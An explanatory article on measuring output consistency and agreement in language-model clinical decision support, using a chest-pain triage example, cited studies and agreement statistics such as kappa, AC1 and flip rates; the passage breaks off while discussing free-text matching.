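# Output consistency across models and configurations as a safety measure for clinical decision support built on language models

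## What does it mean for a clinical language-model system to be consistent?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians or patients a suggestion about a specific case, such as a diagnosis, an urgency level or a treatment. *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes most existing systems as explicit rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor prescribes a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy. The same record and prescription always produce the same warning. Newer systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to generate text. These systems can give different suggestions at different times for a patient whose record has not changed.

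Output consistency is the degree to which the outputs for a case stay the same when something that should not matter clinically changes. Some developers and researchers judge a system partly by it. However, studies differ a good deal in what they change and in what they count as the same output.

### The parts of a pipeline

A clinical system usually contains more than a language model. The base model is the general-purpose model the system runs on, which a developer can replace with another. Instructions specify the task and the format of the reply. Retrieval is a search step that finds relevant documents, such as a chest-pain guideline, and adds passages from them to the model's input. Checking steps inspect the output and may block or correct it. The full system is the complete pipeline as its developers intend people to use it. A variant is the same pipeline with one part changed or removed.

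*Medi-Gemma* (Quadri, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for wound care. When a question concerns a particular patient, ordinary code extracts the patient's number, looks up the latest validated entry in the records and adds it to the model's input, where it overrides anything else. A separate module maps clinical terms to fixed risk pathways, and a phrase filter checks the output for rule violations. The lookup and the risk pathways give the same result on every run, but the language model may not.

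Some of the variation in a language model's output is deliberate. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software uses those probabilities to draw one at random. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one, which should remove all the variation.

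Even when a language model is set to always pick the most likely token, the same input can produce different outputs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the token probabilities in one patient's case. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text continues from that token.

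Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, tested output consistency on a related task, judging whether the documents for a blood glucose meter satisfy a given requirement. With software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size, the open model Gemma 4 31B returned 350 outputs that matched its reference outputs character for character. With that software switched off and all else equal, the text varied on 58 of 70 requests and the verdict varied on 5.

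### One patient, four kinds of change

Chest pain is a natural test case. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation from the US Food and Drug Administration, Faruq and Deoras (2026) give the example of software that uses ECG reports and cardiac enzyme results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. They class this decision as time-critical.

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department after two hours of chest pressure. She is sweating, and her first ECG looks normal. A nurse enters these details into a decision support system. It returns level 2 on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It also suggests a repeat test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, and adds a short reason and a passage from a guideline.

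In a **repeated run**, the nurse submits exactly the same text again. Since nothing has changed, she could reasonably require the same output character for character, or she could settle for the same urgency level, or for the same level based on the same guideline passage. The measured consistency depends heavily on which standard she chooses. Suzuki sent identical requests, five times a day on two days, to 14 commercial deployments of current models, and in 12 of them the verdict changed on at least one request. For one model, Claude Opus 5.5, a day's five runs all gave the same verdict on 59 of 70 requests, the same cited passages on 47, and the same full text on none.

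Text similarity is a poor measure of a clinical system's consistency. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) compared three models that each wrote 20 prescriptions for each of six clinical scenarios at temperature zero. GPT-4.1 never produced the same text twice, but the meaning of its prescriptions stayed stable. Only 27.5% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's outputs were unique, so its high similarity score came largely from duplicated text.

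An older experiment used patients more like the one in the example. Heston and Lewis (2024), in *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 the same simulated patients in five separate sessions. One set of patients was described only by the seven yes-or-no items of the TIMI score, a standard cardiac risk tool that adds one point for each "yes". ChatGPT-4 used its own weights instead, and they changed between sessions. Recent aspirin use subtracted 0.35 points in one session and added 0.70 in another. On another set, with 44 details per patient, a majority of the five sessions agreed on a diagnostic category only 56% of the time.

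A consistent system should assign the same urgency level and suggest the same test when a question is reworded. For example, a nurse might type the patient's own words, "it's like a weight sitting on me and I'm really scared", instead of "pressure in the chest". The wording of the reply can differ, because it may echo the input. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reports that when researchers paraphrased questions about tissue slides for four pathology systems, between 8% and 23% of the answers changed, but average accuracy did not detectably change. This can happen because if ten answers go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right, the average stays the same.

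How much rewording matters varies a lot by model. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement across differently worded prompts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.964 and GPT-5 reached 0.947 in the harder of two settings, in which weaker models degraded markedly. (The wording there belonged to the task prompt. When a developer rewrites a system's standing instructions, the result is a variant.)

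A developer can test consistency by changing or removing a component, which researchers call an ablation. If the developer switches off retrieval and runs the case again, the system has no guideline passages to quote, so the comparison has to rest on the urgency level and the suggested test. The result also depends on where in the pipeline the outputs are compared. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes MedDEx, a system that combines a language model with fixed rules to plan cancer treatment. Removing its tumour-stage calculator lowered the share of exactly correct stages by 18.8 points but the end-to-end score by only 1.3, so a comparison of final plans alone would have shown little change.

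A developer may change the base model but keep the instructions, retrieval and checks. Two base models will rarely write the same sentences, so "the same output" has to mean the same category or the same meaning. Someone then has to decide, for example, whether "repeat troponin in three hours" is the same advice as "admit for observation". Even the same base model can behave differently depending on how it is accessed. Suzuki used Claude Haiku 4.5 through two commercial routes, with the same version and settings. Its text varied on 31 of 70 requests through one route and on 2 through the other.

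Run-to-run variation also confounds the other three comparisons. If the urgency level changes from 2 to 3 after the developer removes retrieval, the removal may be the cause, or the level might have changed anyway on a second run of the full system. Suzuki points out that a single difference after a change cannot be interpreted without repeated runs.

### Accuracy, and the four combinations

None of these comparisons shows whether level 2 was the right level. Accuracy measures that, as the share of cases on which the output matches the reference answer, which is whatever answer the evaluators treat as correct. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) notes that reference answers vary widely in rigour, from diagnosis codes already in the chart to the consensus of an expert panel. The choice of reference answer can change whether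 an output counts as correct. A panel might well assign the woman with chest pain to level 2 based on what the nurse knew at the time, even if her later record shows that she had acid reflux.

Reference answers are also uncertain, because physicians sometimes disagree. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the majority vote of three physicians as the correct answer for each triage decision, and individual physicians' answers matched it 90.5% of the time.

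Consistency and accuracy can combine in four ways. In the table's example, the panel's answer for the patient is level 2 and the nurse runs the case five times.

| Pattern | Urgency level on five runs | All five identical? | Runs that match the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and right | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | Yes | 5 |
| Inconsistent, mostly right | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 | No | 4 |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3, 4, 3, 5, 4 | No | 0 |
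| Consistent and wrong | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | Yes | 0 |

The table has no row for "inconsistent and entirely right" because two different levels cannot both be correct when there is only one reference answer. A system that is correct on every run is therefore perfectly consistent in whatever the evaluators score, but a perfectly consistent system can still be wrong. The wording or the cited passages could vary even when the scored answer does not.

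In the last row, the output is always level 4, which could leave a woman with a possible heart attack in the waiting room. Anyone who runs the case twice has a fair chance of noticing a problem in the two inconsistent rows, but here a second run would only reassure them. A score based on whether the five levels match is perfect for both this row and the first, because the calculation doesn't use the reference answer.

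Even consistency scores based on whether answers are right or wrong can fail to indicate correctness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores whether a system succeeds or fails uniformly on repeated attempts at a task. The formula gives the maximum score both to a system that always succeeds and to one that always fails. It is designed to measure reliability separately from capability, so the score cannot be read as a sign of correctness.

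*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) calls models that are consistent but inaccurate "reliably wrong". Among the small open models in the paper, Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers to medical questions across rewordings but had the lowest accuracy, between 33.0% and 43.5% depending on the question set.

### Reliability and validity

In measurement theory, an instrument is reliable if it gives the same value when someone repeats the measurement, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a ward scale reads 5 kg too high, and a 60 kg patient steps on it five times and gets 65 kg each time. The scale is perfectly reliable, but any drug dose a nurse calculates by body weight from that reading will be about 8% too large. Repeated weighing won't reveal the error, but testing the scale with a known weight will.

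The known weight corresponds to the reference answer and has the same weakness. *Impact of instrument error on the estimated prevalence of overweight and obesity*, a paper on scales and height boards in population surveys, acknowledges that nobody can determine a true value, so people use a conventional one in practice.

Three of the four kinds of change have a counterpart in this tradition. A repeated run resembles a retest with the same instrument, a reworded question resembles a parallel form of the same exam, and a different base model resembles a second rater. *Replicability. Politics and Poetics of Accountability, Validation and Legitimation* recounts that textbooks also recommend using a second set of scales. This helps when the errors of the two sets are independent. If one workshop set both 5 kg too high, their readings will match even though both are wrong. Two base models trained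 on much the same text could similarly agree on a wrong answer.

Unreliability, however, is damaging in itself. If a scale shows 52, 71 and 60 kg for the same patient, no single reading is a valid guide to her weight, even if the average is right.

### Change that should happen

Clinicians also want the output to change when the clinical facts do, such as when a repeat troponin comes back raised. The four comparisons above treat change as a defect, so a program that assigned level 3 to every patient would pass all of them. A model that always answers "negative" would also be perfectly consistent. McKinney and colleagues point out that if 5% of notes document a condition, such a model is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it.

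A system can be stable on identical input without losing this responsiveness. Suzuki's pipeline produced exactly the same text on repeated runs, but still gave different verdicts for different devices on 19 of the 20 questions it assessed for more than one device.

Language models used for triage can fail to change their answers when new evidence arrives. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, growing portions of conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked for an urgency level at five points. The first four turns contained the main complaint, and vital signs and history followed. Deleting the first four turns affected how well the models' urgency levels matched the reference answers, but deleting blocks of later turns made almost no difference, even though the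 models could pick out the relevant facts from those turns. In the four open models, where the researchers could inspect the probabilities, the correct level became less probable as the conversation went on.

Three emergency clinicians worked through 50 of the same conversations and could choose when to commit to a level. They tended to wait for the later turns, and each scored at least 0.887 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference levels. The best model scored 0.295. The conversations were simulated, and real ones may be messier, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. A consistency test that altered only the later turns would have made these models look stable despite their low scores.

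Some changes to a case should change the output, but it is not always obvious which ones. If the woman with chest pain were 66 instead of 58, she would move up an age band in the HEART score, another cardiac risk tool, so a different output could be appropriate. It is harder to decide whether a change in tone should matter. Gourabathina and colleagues had a model rewrite patients' descriptions in more emotional, more hesitant or differently gendered language, then compared five language models with physicians who read the same versions. Because the rewriting might have altered the medical content, they repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same. In these cases, physicians' accuracy changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0.

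Using physicians as the standard for what counts as irrelevant seems about as good a solution as any available, though the researchers acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove two descriptions clinically equivalent. For example, "I'm really scared" might be an incidental detail, or it might express the sense of impending doom that some patients report during a heart attack.

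## Why is agreement treated as a safety measure?

Agreement is the share of cases on which two or more systems, variants or runs give the same output. Once developers have decided which changes should not affect the output, they can measure agreement without knowing the correct answers. This is a large advantage in medicine, where reference answers are expensive and, for some questions, do not exist.

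Running a system again takes only computer time, while reference answers to check it against can be hard to get. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model that checks patients' prescriptions for safety problems, using general-practice records from England's National Health Service (NHS). The first plan was to take reference answers from the codes that staff enter after a medication review. This failed because the codes barely predicted whether prescriptions would change. In the three months after a review, 30.8% of medications changed if the codes indicated a problem, and 30.2% changed if they indicated none. An experienced clinician therefore assessed 277 patients one at a time, but this gave only one person's judgement, which differed from established prescribing-safety rules for 22 of the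 73 patients the rules had flagged.

Some clinical questions have no single right answer, however long experts study them. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked models about a 72-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat who takes a blood thinner to prevent strokes. Doctors have just sealed a bleeding ulcer in her stomach. Restarting the drug now risks another bleed, but waiting risks a stroke. Guidelines give limited direction and hospital doctors disagree, so accuracy is hard to define, but it is still possible to check whether a model gives the same advice when asked again.

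Agreement is also useful when a system changes after a hospital has approved it. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) points out that companies hosting language models update them, sometimes without a new version number. It proposes that the organisation using the model block each update until it passes tests for that organisation's own risks. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of cases whenever the model, the instructions or the retrieval changes. Comparing the results with earlier outputs is meant to catch new factual errors or weakened refusals while allowing the wording to vary. The comparison can also save reviewers' time. If a new base model changes the urgency level on 40 of 1,000 stored cases, clinicians can start with those 40. Reviewing only those cases would miss any where the old and new models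 give the same wrong level.

A further reason is fairness, since two patients with the same clinical facts should get the same advice. *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry* (Panda, Bose and Joshi, 2026) had four models score the risk of hospitalisation for 50 synthetic patient profiles. It then inserted up to 50 details with little or no medical relevance, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. As details were added, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from their original values under all four prompt styles tested. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the trend was not statistically significant under most of them. Normand and colleagues ran a similar check by adding the patient's ethnicity to each record as White, Asian or Black. The system's average score hardly changed (0.472, 0.474 and 0.471), although similar averages do not rule out different advice for individual patients.

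Comparing variants can also show that a system depends heavily on one component. When Normand and colleagues replaced the base model, gpt-oss-120b, with Gemma 3 27B and kept the instructions and records the same, the mean score fell from 0.459 to 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing how much gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering only moved its score between 0.426 and 0.459. A hospital would want to know this before its vendor withdraws a base model. Measuring agreement alone would show that the outputs depend on the base model, but not which model is better.

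Perhaps the strongest reason is that users can see that outputs disagree before anyone knows which one is right. In the chest-pain case, a nurse who gets level 2 on one run and level 4 on the next can call a doctor straight away.

Scoring against a reference answer can miss inconsistency between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are language-model systems that take actions, in this case placing orders in a simulated hospital record. Each agent attempted the same 50 tasks five times. Llama-3.1-8B, at a temperature of 0.7, placed an order at least once on 43 tasks, and on 26 of those it placed an order in some runs but not others. On 22 of the 43, the benchmark reported "fail" all five times although the orders differed. The two models in the experiment are small, so these rates probably don't carry over to the large models of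 late 2026, but the scoring method would have the same limitation with any model.

### How much do outputs vary in practice?

Normand and colleagues ran their medication system ten times per patient. The standard deviation of each patient's scores averaged 0.192, and the gap between the best and worst runs averaged 0.554. Only 27 of 190 patients (14.2%) had a standard deviation below 0.1, which the researchers call highly consistent.

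These figures need some care, because the score measures how well a run matches the clinician's reference answers and not whether two runs give the same advice. A run scores 1 if the system and the clinician both see no problem, and 0 if only one of them sees a problem. If both see one, the score depends on how well the listed problems and proposed actions match. Suppose one run wrongly advises stopping a statin and another wrongly advises doubling it. If neither run gets anything else right, both score 0, so they look perfectly consistent. For a patient with no problem, on the other hand, a single stray warning moves the score from 1 to 0. The average of 0.192 could therefore understate or overstate how much the advice varied. (A language model did the marking, but its own scores varied much less when it marked the same output again, with an average standard deviation of 0.041.)

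The yes-or-no decision to flag a patient is easier to interpret. When the system flagged a patient on the first run, it did so again in 96.4% of further runs, but when it first found nothing, it repeated that result in only 62.9%. The clinician found no missed problems among the patients the system had cleared, so most of the later flags for these patients were probably false alarms. A practice that ran the system once would see only some of these false alarms.

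Normand and colleagues also use these rates to estimate how much the system's output influenced the clinician, who could see it. They calculate that the system would agree with itself on 87.8% of patients and treat this as a ceiling on its accuracy. The observed figure was 95.7%, and they attribute the difference to the system's influence on the clinician. The clinician may well have been influenced, but self-agreement is not a ceiling on accuracy. For example, if a system makes the right yes-or-no decision 90% of the time for every patient, and its errors are independent, two runs will match only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

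*Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 107 cases of pancreatic and biliary cancer from a Korean hospital's tumour board, a meeting at which specialists decide on treatment together. Each model read the same written summary of each case four times, in separate sessions, and chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance and further tests. Depending on the model, between 12.8% and 30.2% of the later answers differed from the first.

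| Model | Later answers that differed from the first | First answer matched the board | Most common answer matched the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 67.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.0% | 48.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 72.9% | 69.3% |

The last column leaves out between five and ten cases per model that had no single most common answer.

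A hospital that tested each model once would have picked GPT-4o, the least stable of the four. Averaged over all four runs, GPT-4o matched the board 64.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 72.4%. This is good evidence against choosing a model from a single run. Jo and colleagues argue that consistency is essential because clinicians expect similar conclusions from the same information. Jo and colleagues would require any hospital using such a model to fix its version and revalidate it periodically. Fixing the version may not be possible in a consumer interface. The one they used for GPT-5.2 routed each query to one of two variants of the model, and users could not see which had answered.

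Landon and colleagues asked six models their question about the blood thinner and three similar questions, repeating each question five times per model. Three models mostly advised restarting the drug and three mostly advised waiting. On some questions, a model gave one recommendation three times and the opposite twice. In a blog post on the study, Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health-policy institute, calls the disagreement between models "not entirely surprising", since six clinicians would probably disagree too. Disagreement between runs of the same model was more surprising. Four questions with five runs each are enough to show that such reversals happen, but not how common they are.

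Newer models have replaced most of these, but the problem remains. In Suzuki's tests of device documents, one requirement was that a study include at least two glucose meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the same document against this requirement five times in a day. Suzuki reports that two runs gave opposite verdicts, citing different studies in the document, and that in the other three the model answered that it could not determine whether the requirement was met.

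### Don't clinicians disagree as well?

Experts do disagree, sometimes by a lot. In *Consensus in determining the resectability of locally progressed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Wittel, Lubgan and colleagues, 2019), five experienced pancreatic surgeons judged scans from the same 200 patients, a task close to the tumour board's. Three surgeons judged complete removal of the tumour impossible in 72% to 75% of patients, while the other two did so in 88.5% and 91.4%. They agreed well on clearly advanced tumours and much less on borderline ones.

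The models in the Korean study had trouble with similar cases. In 17 of the 107 cases, all four gave a first answer that differed from the board's. None of these 17 was among the 31 cases in which surgeons judged the tumour anatomically impossible to remove.

Medication reviews also vary between clinicians. In *Pharmacist-led medication reviews for geriatric residents in German long-term care facilities*, pharmacists found 36% of the drug-related problems on an expert list, and the rate for individual pharmacists ranged from 15% to 100%. In *Introducing a pharmacist-led transmural care program to reduce drug-related problems*, a geriatrician and a clinical pharmacist rated the importance of the same 141 recommendations. The geriatrician rated 15 of them as having major importance, and the pharmacist rated none that highly.

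Because surgeons disagree with each other, some of the mismatch between a system and its reference answers is excusable. If five surgeons cannot agree whether a tumour is removable, a model that disagrees with one hospital's board on a borderline case is not necessarily wrong. Disagreement between different base models is also less alarming, because it resembles disagreement between surgeons.

Variation between clinicians does not excuse a system that contradicts itself. The comparable human test would have one surgeon read the same scan on two days without recognising it, and Wittel and colleagues did not run that test. A surgeon who seldom considers a tumour removable has reasons, and colleagues can ask about them. If a system recommends surgery in one session and chemotherapy in the next for the same case, nothing about the patient explains the difference. Variation between clinicians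 is also partly a failing of medicine, so matching it is a low standard.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers vary more on questions that divide doctors, in which case instability could serve as a warning. The study posed 50 ethical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will, to 25 physicians once and to 12 models ten times each. On 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same answer in at least nine of ten runs on 82% of the dilemmas, and how much its answers varied was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were (the average correlation was −0.005). These models were far steadier than the ones Landon and colleagues tested, perhaps because they were newer or because the dilemmas ruled out deferring the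 decision.

That steadiness has a drawback. Patients who see 25 different doctors encounter a range of priorities, for example in how much weight each doctor gives to a patient's own wishes. If all those patients use one model, they get one set of priorities, which Chandak and colleagues warn would spread at scale. A consistent error in a widely used system likewise affects everyone who has the relevant condition, rather than only one doctor's patients.

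### From "stable" to "safe"

All of this makes a good case for treating instability as a warning sign. Treating agreement as a safety measure requires the further assumption that a system whose output stays the same is less likely to harm patients. Jo and colleagues come close to this assumption when they suggest, based on differences in stability, that some models may suit complex cancer decisions better than others. Their most stable model matched the board most often on average, but their least stable model came second.

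A program that always recommended chemotherapy would be perfectly stable, like the model that answers "negative" for every patient. It would match the Korean board on 77 of 107 cases (72.0%), about as often as Gemini 3 Pro, but it would recommend against surgery in all 25 cases where the board chose to operate.

Real models also repeat mistakes. One of the questions from Landon and colleagues concerned a man recovering from pneumonia whose creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had risen slightly. In all five runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending him home, and it consistently misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence, a model trained on biomedical literature, was the only one that kept the same recommendation across runs for all four questions. It was also the only one that did not mention the woman's risk of stroke in the question about the blood thinner.

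In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a model called Luna Decisions gave the same answer in all three runs to every question it completed. Its accuracy was 89.08% each time, so it repeated the same wrong answers on more than 130 questions. Stable models can also share a tendency in what they prioritize. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) compared 137 physicians with seven models, each simulating 137 different physicians. The models' ratings of which preventive services to discuss varied much less than the physicians' ratings. Physicians were divided over advice on diet, exercise and weight, with 38% giving it high priority, compared with 8.8% of the simulated physicians.

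Some evidence suggests that stability can even be a bad sign. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that in six models, more consistent answers to a clinical question tended to come with less faithful stated reasoning (a correlation of −0.47). One possible explanation is that a model repeats its answer because it has found a shortcut, such as matching a familiar phrase to a familiar diagnosis, which would give the wrong answer for some patients. Stable systems may still be safer overall, but testing this requires the reference answers that agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

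## How is agreement calculated, and what can the number hide?

Researchers use several formulas to calculate agreement, and these can give very different numbers for the same outputs. The numbers differ most when one outcome is rare, as true emergencies often are in triage.

### Two systems and a rare emergency

Suppose two triage systems read the same 1,000 cases, and each decides whether to flag a case as an emergency.

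| | System B flags | System B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| System A does not flag | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the number of matching outputs divided by the number of cases: (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. Nearly all of these matches are patients whom neither system flagged. Each system flags 50 patients, but they have only 20 in common, so agreement on the emergency label is 40%. (The general formula is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of cases both systems flag, and b and c are the numbers that only one of them flags.)

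Some matches would happen by luck. If each system flagged 5% of patients at random, both would flag 0.05 × 0.05 of them and neither would flag 0.95 × 0.95, so their outputs would match on 90.5% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Here A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. With more than two labels, the two systems' rates of using each label are multiplied together, and C is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37.

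Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term. If π is the average share of cases to which the systems give a label, and K is the number of labels, then

C = Σ π(1 − π) / (K − 1)

where Σ means a sum over the labels. For the triage systems, C is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.93. The idea behind it is that raters guess on only some cases, and on fewer of them when one label dominates, so luck explains few of the matches.

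The difference between kappa and AC1 is easier to see by counting disagreements. Random flagging at these rates would produce 95 disagreements in 1,000 cases. The two systems had 60, which is 37% fewer, so kappa is 0.37. AC1 in effect compares the 60 with 905, the number of agreements random flagging would produce. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) explains that when two raters use a label equally often, AC1 uses the chance rate of disagreement where kappa uses the chance rate of agreement.

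If emergencies were common, the choice would not matter. In the second row of the next table, the systems still have 60 disagreements, but each flags half of the patients. In the third row, system A flags 50 patients and system B flags none.

| Comparison | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on the emergency label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each system flags 50 | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 | 40% |
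| Each system flags 500 | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 94% |
| A flags 50, B flags none | 95% | 0 | 0.95 | 0% |

Replacing system B with a program that never raises an alarm therefore increases both percent agreement and AC1. This is a serious weakness in a safety measure, and it makes the advice of Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, hard to accept for triage. They suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate, because kappa can be close to zero even when raters agree on most cases.

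In data published by Zec and colleagues, three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Their agreement was 0.04 by kappa and 0.88 by AC1. Kappa is the better guide to whether these evaluators can recognise a community trial, although Zec and colleagues consider it misleading. One evaluator chose "individual" for all 57 trials, while the other two chose "community" for four and six trials. The published figures imply that those two agreed on "community" for only one trial.

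Verbal labels add to the confusion because the same ratings can get different labels under kappa and AC1. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* sets out a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, who acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary. On that scale, the triage systems' kappa of 0.37 is "fair" and their AC1 of 0.93 is "almost perfect". The same happens with real patients. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial").

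Geijer and colleagues advise against using this scale for AC1, but *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* counts 0.80 or more as excellent for both kappa and AC1. Geijer and colleagues also warn that kappa values from different studies are not comparable, because kappa depends on how common the condition is.

### Panels of more than two

With three or more systems, "percent agreement" can mean the share of cases on which all of them match, or the share on which two systems match, averaged over all pairs. For the 57 trials, Zec and colleagues report an observed agreement of 0.842, which is 48 of 57 and so appears to count only unanimous cases. Agreement averaged over pairs of evaluators was about 0.89.

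Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two raters by averaging agreement over pairs of raters. If n of N raters choose a given label for a case, they form n(n − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Adding these fractions over the labels gives the agreement on that case, and averaging over all cases gives A. The chance term C is the sum of π² over the labels. A and C then go into the same formula as before.

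Researchers who compare many base models often describe each case separately. The majority share is the number of models that chose the most common answer, divided by the size of the panel. Shannon entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of models that chose an answer, and ln is the natural logarithm. If 33 of 34 models choose one answer and one chooses another, the majority share is 33/34, or 0.97. The entropy is −(33/34) ln(33/34) − (1/34) ln(1/34), or about 0.13. Agreement averaged over pairs is 0.94, and unanimous agreement is zero. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) reports a median entropy of about 0.13 for 34 models given radiology questions with retrieved evidence.

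Entropy also depends on how the minority splits. Suppose 20 of the 34 models choose one answer, for a majority share of 0.59. If the other 14 all choose the same alternative, the entropy is 0.68, but if they split 5, 5 and 4 over three alternatives, it is 1.13. This difference might matter to a clinician, since a panel split between two diagnoses gives more guidance than one split among four.

The maximum entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of options, so it is 1.39 for a question with four options and 1.61 for one with five. Farajiamiri and colleagues used both kinds of question. Some software uses base 2 instead, which would turn 0.13 into 0.19. Neither entropy nor the majority share depends on which answer is correct, so both would be the same if the lone dissenting model were right.

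### What counts as a flip?

A flip rate measures how often an output changes, but studies define it in at least three ways. For example, suppose five runs on the woman with chest pain return levels 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2.

- *PSF-Med* (2026) counts a question as flipped if any rewording changes the model's yes-or-no answer. By that rule, this case counts as a full flip.
- *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) uses the share of pairs that disagree. Four of the ten pairs include the level 3, so the rate is 40%.
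- Chandak and colleagues use the share of runs that depart from the majority decision, which would be one in five, or 20%.

The first definition also depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. If each rewording independently has a 5% chance of changing the answer, five of them will flip 23% of questions and ten will flip 40%. *PSF-Med* compared its measure with a pairwise one on 500 questions and found that the models ranked in the same order under both. The choice of measure therefore may not affect which model looks best, but rates from different studies can't be compared without checking their definitions.

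Flip rates can miss large changes in probability that stay on one side of a threshold. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) tested how details such as being a caregiver affect models' choices between two people in medical allocation. For the caregiver detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash had the study's largest average shift in probability, but its choice flipped only 19% of the time. Its probability often started well below 50%, so even a large increase did not bring it to that threshold. GPT-5-mini's probabilities shifted less on average, but its choice flipped 81% of the time.

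A flip rate needs a baseline because outputs vary between identical runs. Chandak and colleagues measured one by repeating the original wording, and found a flip rate of 3%. The average flip rate for reworded dilemmas was below 9%, and the difference from the baseline was not statistically significant.

A flip rate close to the baseline can hide a real effect. *Instability Floors* (2026), which studies whether a patient's demographic details change the actions of clinical systems, explains why. Suppose a system recommends intensive care with probability p for one version of a case and q for another. Single runs on the two versions will differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same version will differ with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two versions. The flip rate therefore exceeds the baseline by only (p − q)².

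If changing the patient's ethnicity raised the chance that the system recommends intensive care from 50% to 60%, the flip rate would be 50% against a baseline of 49%. Few studies would detect a one-point difference. Comparing how often the system recommends intensive care for each version of the case would show the full ten-point difference.

A low baseline isn't always reassuring. *Instability Floors* points out that a system may give consistent answers about painkillers simply because the patient has little pain, which makes the decision easy.

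### When the output is free text

All of these formulas require a decision about whether two outputs match. This is simple for urgency levels, but for a paragraph of advice, researchers have to choose a method, and each method misses different things.

Exact match counts two texts as the same only if every character is identical. This works for codes and urgency levels, but it is too strict for prose, where "repeat troponin in three hours" and "recheck troponin after three hours" count as a disagreement.

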